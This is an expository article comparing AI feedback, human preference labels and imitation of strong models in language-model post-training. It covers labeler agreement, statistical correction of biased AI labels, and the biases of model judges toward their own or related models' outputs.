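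In principle, a weaker KL penalty would also help. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.025 would move the original student's center to 80. But 80 is four standard deviations above 40, so only about 30 of the million actions in the student's 500,000 pairs would be that good. The reward model would have almost no data on actions near 80, and the policy could exploit its errors there. Sharma and colleagues give the same reason for not lowering $\beta$ much in practice.

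The result can reverse if the student already produces some answers better than the teacher's typical one. Labels can then pick out those answers, while imitation reproduces the teacher's average answers along with its best. Suppose the student's and teacher's answers both start centered on 80 in the simplified version. Imitation leaves the student at 80, while accurate labels move its center to 90. A developer with no stronger model to imitate is closer to this case.

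The scoring method can also change which policy wins. A policy trained on feedback tends to give fewer kinds of answer than one trained by imitation. Suppose one policy scores 82 on 95% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and another always scores 80. The first has the lower average, about 78, but wins 95% of direct comparisons. Sharma and colleagues note that an occasional terrible answer affects a win rate much less than it affects an average reward.

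The bandit fits standard RLAIF better than the paper's own language-model experiments, in which one answer in every pair came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the preference data contained a GPT-4 answer to every prompt, so a lack of good answers can't explain why the preference stage added so little. GPT-4 may have chosen its own answer so often that its labels showed little more than which answer it had written.

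### Preference training after strong demonstrations

The Allen Institute for AI later trained models with a strong teacher and an equally strong labeler. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 940,000 prompts. They generally kept existing answers written by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote most of the new answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Python problems.

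GPT-4o was also the labeler. For each preference prompt, it typically rated four answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the lower-rated answers. DPO on these pairs and some built in other ways changed the scores as follows.

| Policy | Average score | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
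|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 to 64.7 | 12.4 to 33.5 | 93.1 to 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 to 76.2 | 26.3 to 49.6 | 94.4 to 89.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 to 79.6 | 30.4 to 49.8 | 87.7 to 85.5 |

All three policies improved on average, but AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues used, accounts for about 43% of the average gain at 8 billion parameters, 54% at 70 billion and 89% at 405 billion. On a hard math test, the 8B policy improved by about 10 points, while the 405B policy got 3.5 points worse. The 8B policy also improved by about 8 points on following precise instructions.

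A rise of about 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the two experiments tested different things. Sharma and colleagues used most of their prompts for either demonstrations or preferences. Lambert and colleagues added preference training after a full round of demonstrations, which gave the policy more data as well as a different kind of training.

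GPT-4o may also have been able to write better answers than many of the demonstrations. These included human-written answers, older public datasets and about 100,000 real conversations with earlier versions of GPT-4. Removing those conversations lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5, so the score depends heavily on which demonstrations a policy is trained on. The stage-by-stage scores don't include the matching control, which would be a policy fine-tuned on GPT-4o's own answers to the preference prompts.

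GPT-4o's exact strength seems to have mattered little. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same answers to 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels.

| Labeler | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

The whole range is 0.7 points, while five supervised fine-tuning runs of the 8B model that differed only in random seed ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. But all five labelers were strong models, so the test can't show what a weak one would have done. Geng and colleagues provide better evidence. They built pairs from two small Qwen models without a labeler, and these improved the 8B SFT model about as much as the GPT-4o-labeled data did.

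Training settings made a much larger difference. In an early test, Lambert and colleagues started with an SFT model that had an average score of 55.7 and trained it further on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated answers. Standard DPO lowered the average to 55.2, and PPO reached 55.5 at best. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, reached 52.9. Length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length, raised the average to 57.3 with the best settings but lowered it to 46.8 with the worst.

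A researcher who had tried only ordinary DPO might have concluded that preference training was useless after good demonstrations. SimPO failed at first, but it gained 5.2 points with Geng and colleagues' Qwen pairs after they searched over four learning rates and two dataset sizes. More tuning might likewise have increased the small effect that Sharma and colleagues found with GPT-4 in both roles, although their DPO settings worked well when GPT-3.5 was the teacher.

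The answers that the labeler compares matter too. Lambert and colleagues' final preference data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B policy and 3.3 points for the 70B. They suspect UltraFeedback was less suitable for the larger policy because weaker models had written most of its answers. Including the SFT model's own answers also improved the results.

### When imitation stops helping

More recent open recipes suggest that preference training can still help after imitation has stopped helping. In *Olmo 3*, for example, more imitation of Qwen3-32B made the 7-billion-parameter policy worse, but DPO made it better. The developers then trained both the SFT and DPO versions with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The DPO version did best overall, and the SFT version never overtook it.

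Sharma and colleagues instead found that imitating strong answers was at least as good as preference training. Their base models had little or no earlier instruction training, so they had a lot to learn from GPT-4's demonstrations. Olmo 3's SFT model had already learned what it could from imitation. The value of preference training may therefore depend on how much a policy can still learn by imitation, as well as on the gap in strength between teacher and labeler.

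Small models that their developers have already post-trained can also gain. Curci and colleagues trained two such models on OLMo 2 1B's original preference data, which a model had judged. Qwen2 1.5B Instruct's average score rose by 3.2 points and Gemma 2 2B's by 3.8. Their scores for following precise instructions rose by 9.2 and 12.1 points, respectively. Data from single pairs of models, with no judge, raised the Qwen model's average by only 0.55 points.

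The judge may not be the cause of that difference, since the OLMo 2 data also had more varied answers. Olmo 3's reasoning pairs had no labeler at all. The recent gains therefore show that preference training is still useful after strong SFT, but they provide no consistent evidence that a stronger labeler is the reason.

### Beyond imitation and instruction following

Sharma and colleagues compared AI feedback with imitation of a strong model. None of their policies learned from human preference labels, so their results can't show whether AI labels are better or worse than human ones. But they raise the question of whether imitation could have matched the preference stage in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where PaLM 2 Large labeled summaries for a much smaller policy. Fine-tuning that policy on PaLM 2 Large's own summaries would test this.

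They also warn against concluding that RLHF is unnecessary. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. A contractor asked for hundreds of demonstrations may write short, uninspired answers or not know enough to answer well, but can still recognize a better answer. The same person can therefore be a much stronger labeler than teacher. OpenAI's contractors both wrote demonstrations and compared answers for InstructGPT, so RLHF could have benefited from this gap.

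A language model doesn't have the same difficulty with writing. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that models are often better at generating answers than at judging them, so a model's labels may pass on less of its ability than its answers do. Labels may not be cheaper either. With a 100-token prompt and 300-token answers, a teacher processes 400 tokens to produce a demonstration, while a labeler comparing two answers reads 700 tokens plus its instructions. The cost comparison also depends on prices, because providers often charge more per token written than per token read.

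A demonstration can teach the policy a fact or method it has never produced, while a label on two of the policy's own answers can only change how often it uses what it already has. This favors imitation when the policy is small and a much stronger model is available. The limit on labeling matters less for behavior the policy can already produce but produces too rarely, such as declining a dangerous request.

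Harmlessness may be such a case, and AlpacaEval doesn't measure it. Sharma and colleagues themselves suggest that AI feedback could be a cheap way to make models safer. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the teacher and labeler were probably about equally capable, yet the preference stage made the policy more harmless.

Tülu 3's safety scores, by contrast, fell during preference training at all three sizes. GPT-4o had rated answers on four qualities, none of which was harmlessness. The high starting scores came largely from demonstrations. Without the safety data in supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model's safety score was 74.7 instead of 93.1. A strong labeler's knowledge of harm does little for a policy if the labeler isn't instructed to use it.

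## How good the human labels were

Human labelers vary in strength, just as models do. AI labels can win a comparison because the labeling model is strong, but also because the people worked in a hurry, had vague instructions or had different preferences from the evaluators. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from two very different operations, OpenAI's for summaries and Anthropic's for dialogue.

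### Two ways to collect labels

According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's labelers first completed paid training, during which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers preferred and why. Before comparing two summaries, and without seeing the post, they wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. OpenAI also ran a chat room and office hours for questions, and fired the lowest performers.

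Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took a lighter approach, spot-checking workers' writing on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts. Workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work.

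| | OpenAI's summary labels | Anthropic's dialogue labels |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Freelancers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Mostly US workers on MTurk, some on Upwork |
| Pay | By the hour | Mostly by the task |
| Instructions | Six ranked criteria, with examples | Workers' own sense of "helpful" and "harmful" |
| Basis for keeping workers | Speed and agreement with researchers | Quality of their writing |
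| Agreement with researchers | About 73% | About 63% |

### What the agreement figures measure

Lee and colleagues cite 73–77% as the rate at which OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other. In OpenAI's paper, however, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, both on summaries from a single model. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs in the training data. Their agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

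PaLM 2 Large agreed with highly confident annotators 78% of the time. OpenAI used a similar confidence filter, set so that each labeler's confident choices would agree with researchers 80% of the time. By that standard, PaLM 2 Large was about as good as a human labeler, and probably no better.

If labelers and researchers each pick the better summary 83% of the time and err independently, any two of them agree on 72% of pairs. A majority of three labelers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs. When OpenAI used the majority vote of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% for a single labeler to 77%. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably random.

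But a training budget may be better spent on labeling more pairs than on using several labelers per pair. As before, a label of accuracy $p$ is worth roughly $(2p-1)^2$, which is 0.44 for one labeler and 0.72 for a majority of three. Three labels on three different pairs therefore provide about 1.8 times as much information as three on the same pair. OpenAI usually collected only one label per pair. Dropping uncertain labels, or the workers with the lowest agreement, didn't improve its reward models.

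Researchers who discussed a pair with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Many disagreements may therefore come from oversights rather than differences in taste, although discussion can also make people conform. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) notes that researchers need this kind of help before their judgments can serve as a good baseline. It also suggests that some labelers, perhaps those with strong language skills or a scientific background, may agree with researchers more often than others do.

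Agreement rates differed in other OpenAI projects. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers and authors agreed only 38% of the time on Reddit summaries, but they were choosing among several summaries instead of two, so they were also less likely to agree by chance.

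Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which is low for a choice between two answers. If the researchers were right 83% of the time and all errors were random, the crowdworkers were right about 70% of the time, and each of their labels was worth about a third as much as one of OpenAI's. But random errors can't fully explain the low agreement. If 30% of the labels were random mistakes, even a perfect reward model could match only 70% of them, yet Lee and colleagues trained reward models that matched 76.0% of Anthropic's held-out helpfulness labels and 72.1% of its harmlessness labels.

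So the crowdworkers must have been more consistent than the 63% suggests. Either the researchers were less reliable than this calculation assumes, or the two groups consistently wanted different things. The samples also differed, so the comparison is rough.

### When a model contradicts a person

When a model's label contradicts a person's choice, either may be wrong, or the pair may be a close call. Tao and Li concluded that their 125-million-parameter labeler made the better choice in nearly half of the pairs where it disagreed with Anthropic's crowdworkers. No person re-examined these pairs. The conclusion is based on the gold reward model, which favored the small model's choice in 44.3% of them, and on a similar figure of 46% from GPT-4.

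Both figures are below 50%, so both models sided with the crowdworkers slightly more often than with the small labeler. This is better evidence that the disputed pairs were close than that the small labeler outperformed people. For example, a person could reasonably prefer either response to a user who asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The small labeler chose an answer listing kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the crowdworker chose a reply asking whether the user meant nutrients.

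Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to judge 100 disputed pairs ten times each. On average, it gave its more frequent verdict 66% of the time, compared with 84% for pairs where the small model and the crowdworker had agreed. A fair coin would give about 62%, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on many of the disputed pairs.

Other evidence suggests that a strong model can be more reliable than a single crowdworker. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, about five times each. OpenAI's o3 agreed more closely with the average human score (0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual workers did with the average of the other workers (0.320). The researchers tended to agree with the models when they inspected disagreements, perhaps because workers had limited time or knowledge of the subject. But averaging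 removes much of the workers' random error, so o3 may not be more reliable than the average of five workers.

### The harmlessness puzzle

Evaluators rated Lee and colleagues' policy trained with AI labels harmless more often than the one trained with human labels (88% against 76%). Yet the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human labels less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). The test data contained at most about 2,000 pairs, so some of this accuracy gap may be chance, but even equal accuracy wouldn't explain the 12-point difference between the policies.

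The same mismatch appears in milder form on the other tasks. The AI-trained reward model was less accurate than the human-trained one by 8.2 points on helpfulness and 5.1 points on summaries, but the policies were about equally good. Part of the reason is that the human-trained reward models had an advantage, because their training and test labels came from the same pool of annotators. If that advantage is 5 to 8 points on every task, the AI-trained reward model was better at judging harmlessness, despite its lower score.

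Greater consistency in the AI labels could also help explain the result by widening the gaps between the reward model's scores, rather than by making it more accurate. Random errors in the test labels shouldn't change which reward model tests as more accurate, but random errors in the training labels shrink these gaps. If the labels for a kind of pair are right 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the better answer's score leads by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 points. At 90%, the best lead is 2.20 points. A reward model trained on noisy labels could therefore rank answers well but give the policy only a weak training signal toward the better ones. However, PaLM 2 Large's labels were probabilities, and an uncertain labeler shrinks the gaps too.

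The labelers and the evaluators may also have had different ideas of harm. When both answers were dangerous, a crowdworker's label showed only which was worse, while the evaluators could reject both. PaLM 2 Large's threshold for harm might have been closer to the evaluators'.

Finally, PaLM 2 Large may have detected harms that crowdworkers missed. The held-out labels would contain the same oversights, so a reward model that learned to repeat them would score higher on the test. Detecting those harms would be a real benefit of labeler strength, but a more careful human labeler might have detected them too.

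General carelessness among Anthropic's workers isn't enough of an explanation, because AI labels only matched the helpfulness labels from the same operation. Four experiments could help separate the other explanations.

| Experiment | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Train on the majority of three crowdworkers' labels for each pair | A much more harmless policy would point to random errors in the human labels |
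| Randomly reverse some of PaLM 2 Large's labels | A fall toward 76% would show that consistency matters |
| Have new workers label the pairs using the evaluators' definition of harm | A much more harmless policy would point to the original instructions |
| Have experts discuss and relabel the held-out pairs | A lead for the AI-trained reward model would point to systematic errors in the crowd labels |

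The last experiment would be the cheapest, since it needs only a few hundred new labels and no further training.

### More careful labels and mixed labels

Human labeling was more careful for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset. Up to five annotators scored each answer, at least two people reviewed each annotation, and the developers discarded the work of annotators they didn't trust. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.706, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

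HelpSteer2's agreement figure partly reflects how the developers selected the scores, because they kept only those from the three annotators who agreed most. If five people each flip a coin, at least three will always get the same result, so keeping three who match would produce perfect agreement even though the flips are random. HelpSteer2 uses graded scores rather than two options, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

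*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct choices between answers, with written justifications. It dropped pairs whose average preference was near zero, whereas OpenAI had found uncertain labels worth keeping. Several annotators had judged each dropped pair, so an average near zero probably meant a real tie or disagreement, while OpenAI's uncertain labels usually reflected one person's doubts. A reward model trained on the HelpSteer2-Preference data scored 94.1 on the original RewardBench, the highest score as of October 1, 2024. A policy trained with that reward model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test built from difficult user requests.

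A fairly small set of human labels can evidently be enough to train a very good reward model. But the reward model's score also depends on the starting model, so it doesn't show that careful human labels are better than AI labels. Showing that would require training the same starting model on AI labels for the same pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extends human annotation to a wider range of tasks and languages.

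Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels by training one reward model for summarization on both OpenAI's human labels and labels from PaLM 2 Large. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and evaluators had no preference between the two policies. Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining the labels might work better.

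### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Mixing human labels with a model's labels dilutes the model's bias without removing it. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues instead estimate the bias on a small set of pairs labeled by both people and the model, then subtract it from the training loss.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 67% of them. People label 500 similar pairs and pick the longer answer 58% of the time, while the model picks it 68% of the time on those same 500. The model's bias toward length is about 10 points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 57%. The researchers apply this idea to the DPO loss:

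$$\hat L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in \text{AI}}\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in \text{both}}w_j\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_j)-\ell(\pi;z_j)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the model's label and $z$ is the human label. The first term is the ordinary loss on $N$ AI-labeled pairs. The second measures how much the loss on the $n$ shared pairs changes when AI labels replace human ones. The weights $w_j$ correct for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of answers, and equal 1 if the same model wrote both.

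The correction works best when the model usually agrees with people. In the invented example, 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points. The correction lowers this to 1.7 points if the model and the people disagree on 15% of pairs, but raises it to about 2.5 points if they disagree on 30%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, PaLM 2 Large disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 28% of pairs.

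To test the method, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in existing datasets to imitate AI labels, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a third experiment, Qwen3-1.7B provided the AI labels and a larger Qwen3 model provided the substitute for human labels. The table gives the policies' win rates against the datasets' reference answers, with the policies sampled at low randomness.

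| Task and source of "AI" labels | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | True labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered about 90% of the lost performance when the errors were random reversals, but only 60% when they came from a real model. The first two tests also provide little evidence about the value of the AI labels. A label that is right 60% of the time carries about a twenty-fifth as much information as a perfect one, so in a set of 10,000 pairs, the 8,000 uncorrected labels carry about as much information as 320 true ones. The other 2,000 pairs have true labels, and a policy trained on those alone might have done nearly as well, but the researchers didn't include one.

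The method also treats the human labels as correct. If it were applied to Lee and colleagues' harmlessness data, it would pull PaLM 2 Large's labels toward the crowdworkers' labels, which had produced the less harmless policy. A small human sample is useful only if the labelers are the right standard, so a developer would do better to spend the money on a few careful labels than on many quick ones.

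### What users know that a model may not

A person using an assistant may have better information than any hired labeler. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such feedback helps models correct their answers. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers with and without simulated user feedback explaining the fix. The researchers repeated the test with feedback from real users' conversations.

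They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better.

| Problem and model making the revision | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted error, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
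| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the corrected answer in 34% of cases, but it could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily pick the uncorrected answer in the other 66%. Even so, it often failed to recognize a correction that a user had asked for. Models also seemed to have more trouble judging corrections of errors they couldn't fix on their own. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, but 72.2% if it had needed feedback.

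A stronger labeler would probably catch more of the inserted errors, since they are visible in the text. It might not help when the missing information is something only the user knows or learns by trying out the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any policies on the feedback. Their results from real conversations are also uncertain, because a model decided whether each problem had been fixed and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

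Some user feedback should not become a general preference label. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan has shown what they need, but not what other users want. The researchers' filter kept only 47.9% of the real feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The researchers also found that their human annotators struggled too much to compare the revisions, because the answers were long and covered many specialized subjects. Hired labelers can therefore miss the same corrections that a model misses, even when the user who asked the question would notice them immediately.

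## Judges related to the labeler

Using the labeler or a closely related model as the judge can make AI feedback look better than it is. Experiments have found a large bias toward policies that imitate the judge's answers and a smaller one toward policies that learned only from its preference labels. The best-known comparisons of AI and human labels used human judges, so this bias matters more for research on open models, where GPT-4 has often been both labeler and judge.

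### Winning on style alone

Suppose two policies write equally good answers to every prompt. One learned from people's labels and the other from the labels of a model that favors answers beginning with a restatement of the question. The human-labeled policy begins 20% of its answers this way and the AI-labeled policy 70%. If the two do so independently, only the AI-labeled policy restates the question on 56% of prompts, only the human-labeled one does on 6%, and both or neither do on the other 38%.

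Now let the judge share the labeler's preference, so that restating the question adds one point to an answer's score on the Bradley-Terry scale. With equal quality, that answer wins 73% of the time. The AI-labeled policy's overall win rate is then

$$0.56(0.73) + 0.06(0.27) + 0.38(0.50) \approx 0.62$$

A judge unaffected by the habit of repeating the question would have given 50%. Testing more prompts or swapping the order of the answers wouldn't remove the extra 12 points, because the habit is in the answers themselves. Those points would be a real gain only if users also liked the repetition.

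### From self-preference to preference leakage

Early research on this problem studied models judging their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then compare their own summaries with those by the other models and by people. The models tended to favor their own. When two models compared the same summaries, their average preferences for their own added up to more than 100%, so differences in quality can't fully explain the preference.

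GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that were better at recognizing their own summaries favored them more. But Panickssery and colleagues had no separate measure of quality, so they couldn't say how much of the preference was deserved. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), much of the preference is deserved in capable models, because their answers are better.

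A policy trained on a model's labels is a different model from the labeler, so the bias has to reach it through training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against each other.

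The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. If two students are equally good and their judges equally biased, a score of 24% means each judge prefers its own student 62% of the time. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, with the win rates the scores imply under those assumptions.

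| What the student learned from | Judge | Leakage score | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's answers | The same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Answers from an earlier student of the judge | The earlier student's teacher | 19.3–22.3% | 60–61% |
| A model's answers | Another model in the same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| A model's answers | A model from an older series | 2.8% | 51% |
| A model's preference labels, through DPO | The same model | 5.2% | 53% |

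Preference labels leaked much less than demonstrations, probably because they don't show the policy the model's own wording and layout.

The score may still understate the bias measured against human judgments. It compares one AI judge with another, so any preference that both judges share cancels out. The students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores close to zero, which could mean that neither judge favored its student or that the two judges had the same preferences.

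Judges could favor their students' answers without recognizing them. GPT-4o identified its student's answers no better than chance, though a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as math, and larger on writing and programming.

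### Relatedness and strength

The bias depends on relatedness. In the leakage experiment, replacing Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo, reduced the score from 23.6% to 8.9%. The judges from older series were both weaker and less closely related, so either difference could explain their low score.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favor answers from their own model family, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest and other judges often chose them too, so the Qwen judge's choices alone could not show family preference. The study therefore compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers received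 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the others, a difference of 7.6 points.

The difference was positive for all four families, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and didn't rise or fall with the strength of a family's answers. It remained after controls for length, similarity of style and human verdicts. The average difference, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in a top-ten list from the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

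Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Each judge assigned a typical token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned one in other families' answers, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If labelers also favor familiar text, training on their labels will push a policy toward text that related judges favor.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models favor their own answers more. Panickssery and colleagues found greater self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and note that this contradicts an earlier study. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that stronger models are more biased toward their own answers when those answers are wrong, but are wrong less often.

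The larger effect of labeler strength may be that it makes unrelated models more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favor models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same link between capability and similar mistakes in newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and averaged 92% accuracy on a set of RewardBench questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For five small open models with 66% accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

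This correlation matters when one of these models is the labeler and another is the judge. If both have error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that the judge repeats one of the labeler's errors is

$$P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{labeler wrong}) = e + \rho(1-e)$$

With $e = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, the chance is about 60%, compared with 8% if the errors were independent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, the three models averaged 71% accuracy with a correlation of 0.60, which gives a chance of 72%. Another company's model would therefore often reward a policy for mistakes about harm that it learned from its labeler.

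Errors in the answer key could explain part of the correlation. If two models each erred independently on 5% of questions and the key was wrong on 3%, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, because both would usually disagree with the key where it was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the correlation among their open models, but those models already made so many mistakes that a few more would have little effect on it. If the models are right where they disagree with the key, a policy trained on their labels deserves the credit.

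### Length and style

A judge can favor a policy for its longer answers even when the judge and labeler are unrelated. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists a preference for longer text among the known biases of model judges. Sharma and colleagues suggest that human labelers also implicitly prefer longer, more detailed answers, which would train policies to write them. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and it is easier for a hurried judge to see that an answer is thorough than to check whether it is right.

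Using human judges therefore doesn't help if AI labels have taught a policy to write longer responses than human labels would have. This wasn't a problem in Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment, where both kinds of label produced summaries of about the same length, but extra length may have exaggerated the advantage of Guo and colleagues' large labeler.

The judging instructions can add to the problem. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* asked GPT-4 to rate "level of detail" along with helpfulness and harmlessness.

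### The main comparisons by judge

The table sorts the main experiments by who or what judged the policies.

| Experiment | Judge | Likely direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, constitutional AI | People | Toward AI feedback, because the instructions penalized evasive answers |
| Lee and colleagues | People | Little between AI and human labels on summaries; length favored both over the SFT model |
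| Yang and colleagues, LLaMA labelers | Unrelated model (GPT-4), and people | No clear direction |
| Tao and Li, small labelers | Gold reward model, and GPT-4 | Possibly toward human labels, if the reward model had learned from the same ones |
| Guo and colleagues, PaLM 2 labelers | Model from the same company (Gemini Pro), and people | Toward AI feedback for Gemini Pro |
| Raychev and colleagues, Qwen3 labelers | Larger model of the same family | Toward labelers most like the judge, probably the larger ones |
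| Lambert and colleagues, Tülu 3 | On AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model related to the labeler, GPT-4o | Toward preference training |
| Sharma and colleagues | The labeler itself | Toward AI feedback, but also toward imitation of the labeler |

A judge's relation to the labeler can't explain the harmlessness gains that Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues reported, since people judged both. Guo and colleagues' main result also held with human raters. Tao and Li repeated their evaluation with two other reward models, and AI labels still did at least as well as human ones. If the first reward model favored Anthropic's human labels, the AI-labeled policies would have shared some of the benefit, because their labeler had learned from the same dataset.

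The Tülu 3 policies rose about 20 points on AlpacaEval 2. The leakage experiment suggests an effect of only about 3 points for preference labels, so a related judge probably explains only a small part of the rise.

Sharma and colleagues used the same model and the same prompt for labeling and judging. This should have favored AI feedback, but imitation did at least as well, which seems to strengthen their result.

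However, the imitating policy had learned from the judge's own answers, and a judge favors a model trained on its answers more than one trained on its labels. In the leakage experiment, the implied advantage was about 12 points for demonstrations and 3 for labels. That 9-point difference exceeds imitation's lead of about 6 points for Mistral 7B. The two experiments used different models and opponents, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but the shared judge may have helped imitation more than it helped AI feedback. Having people or an unrelated model judge the same answers would show which it helped more.

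### Remedies and their costs

Human judges avoid the relatedness problem but cost more. At Lee and colleagues' estimated price per label, the roughly 7,400 comparisons needed to distinguish their two summarization labelers would cost about $5,000 with people and $440 with GPT-4. Human verdicts are also noisy. In *Who Judges Matters*, two trained researchers gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs, with ties allowed. More comparisons can average out random disagreement, but not the bias from a one-sided instruction or a shared preference for long answers.

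Using a judge from an unrelated family costs about as much as using a related one and removes the family preference. It doesn't remove errors that most models share, and adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If $k$ judges have errors with average correlation $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better on all three language datasets.

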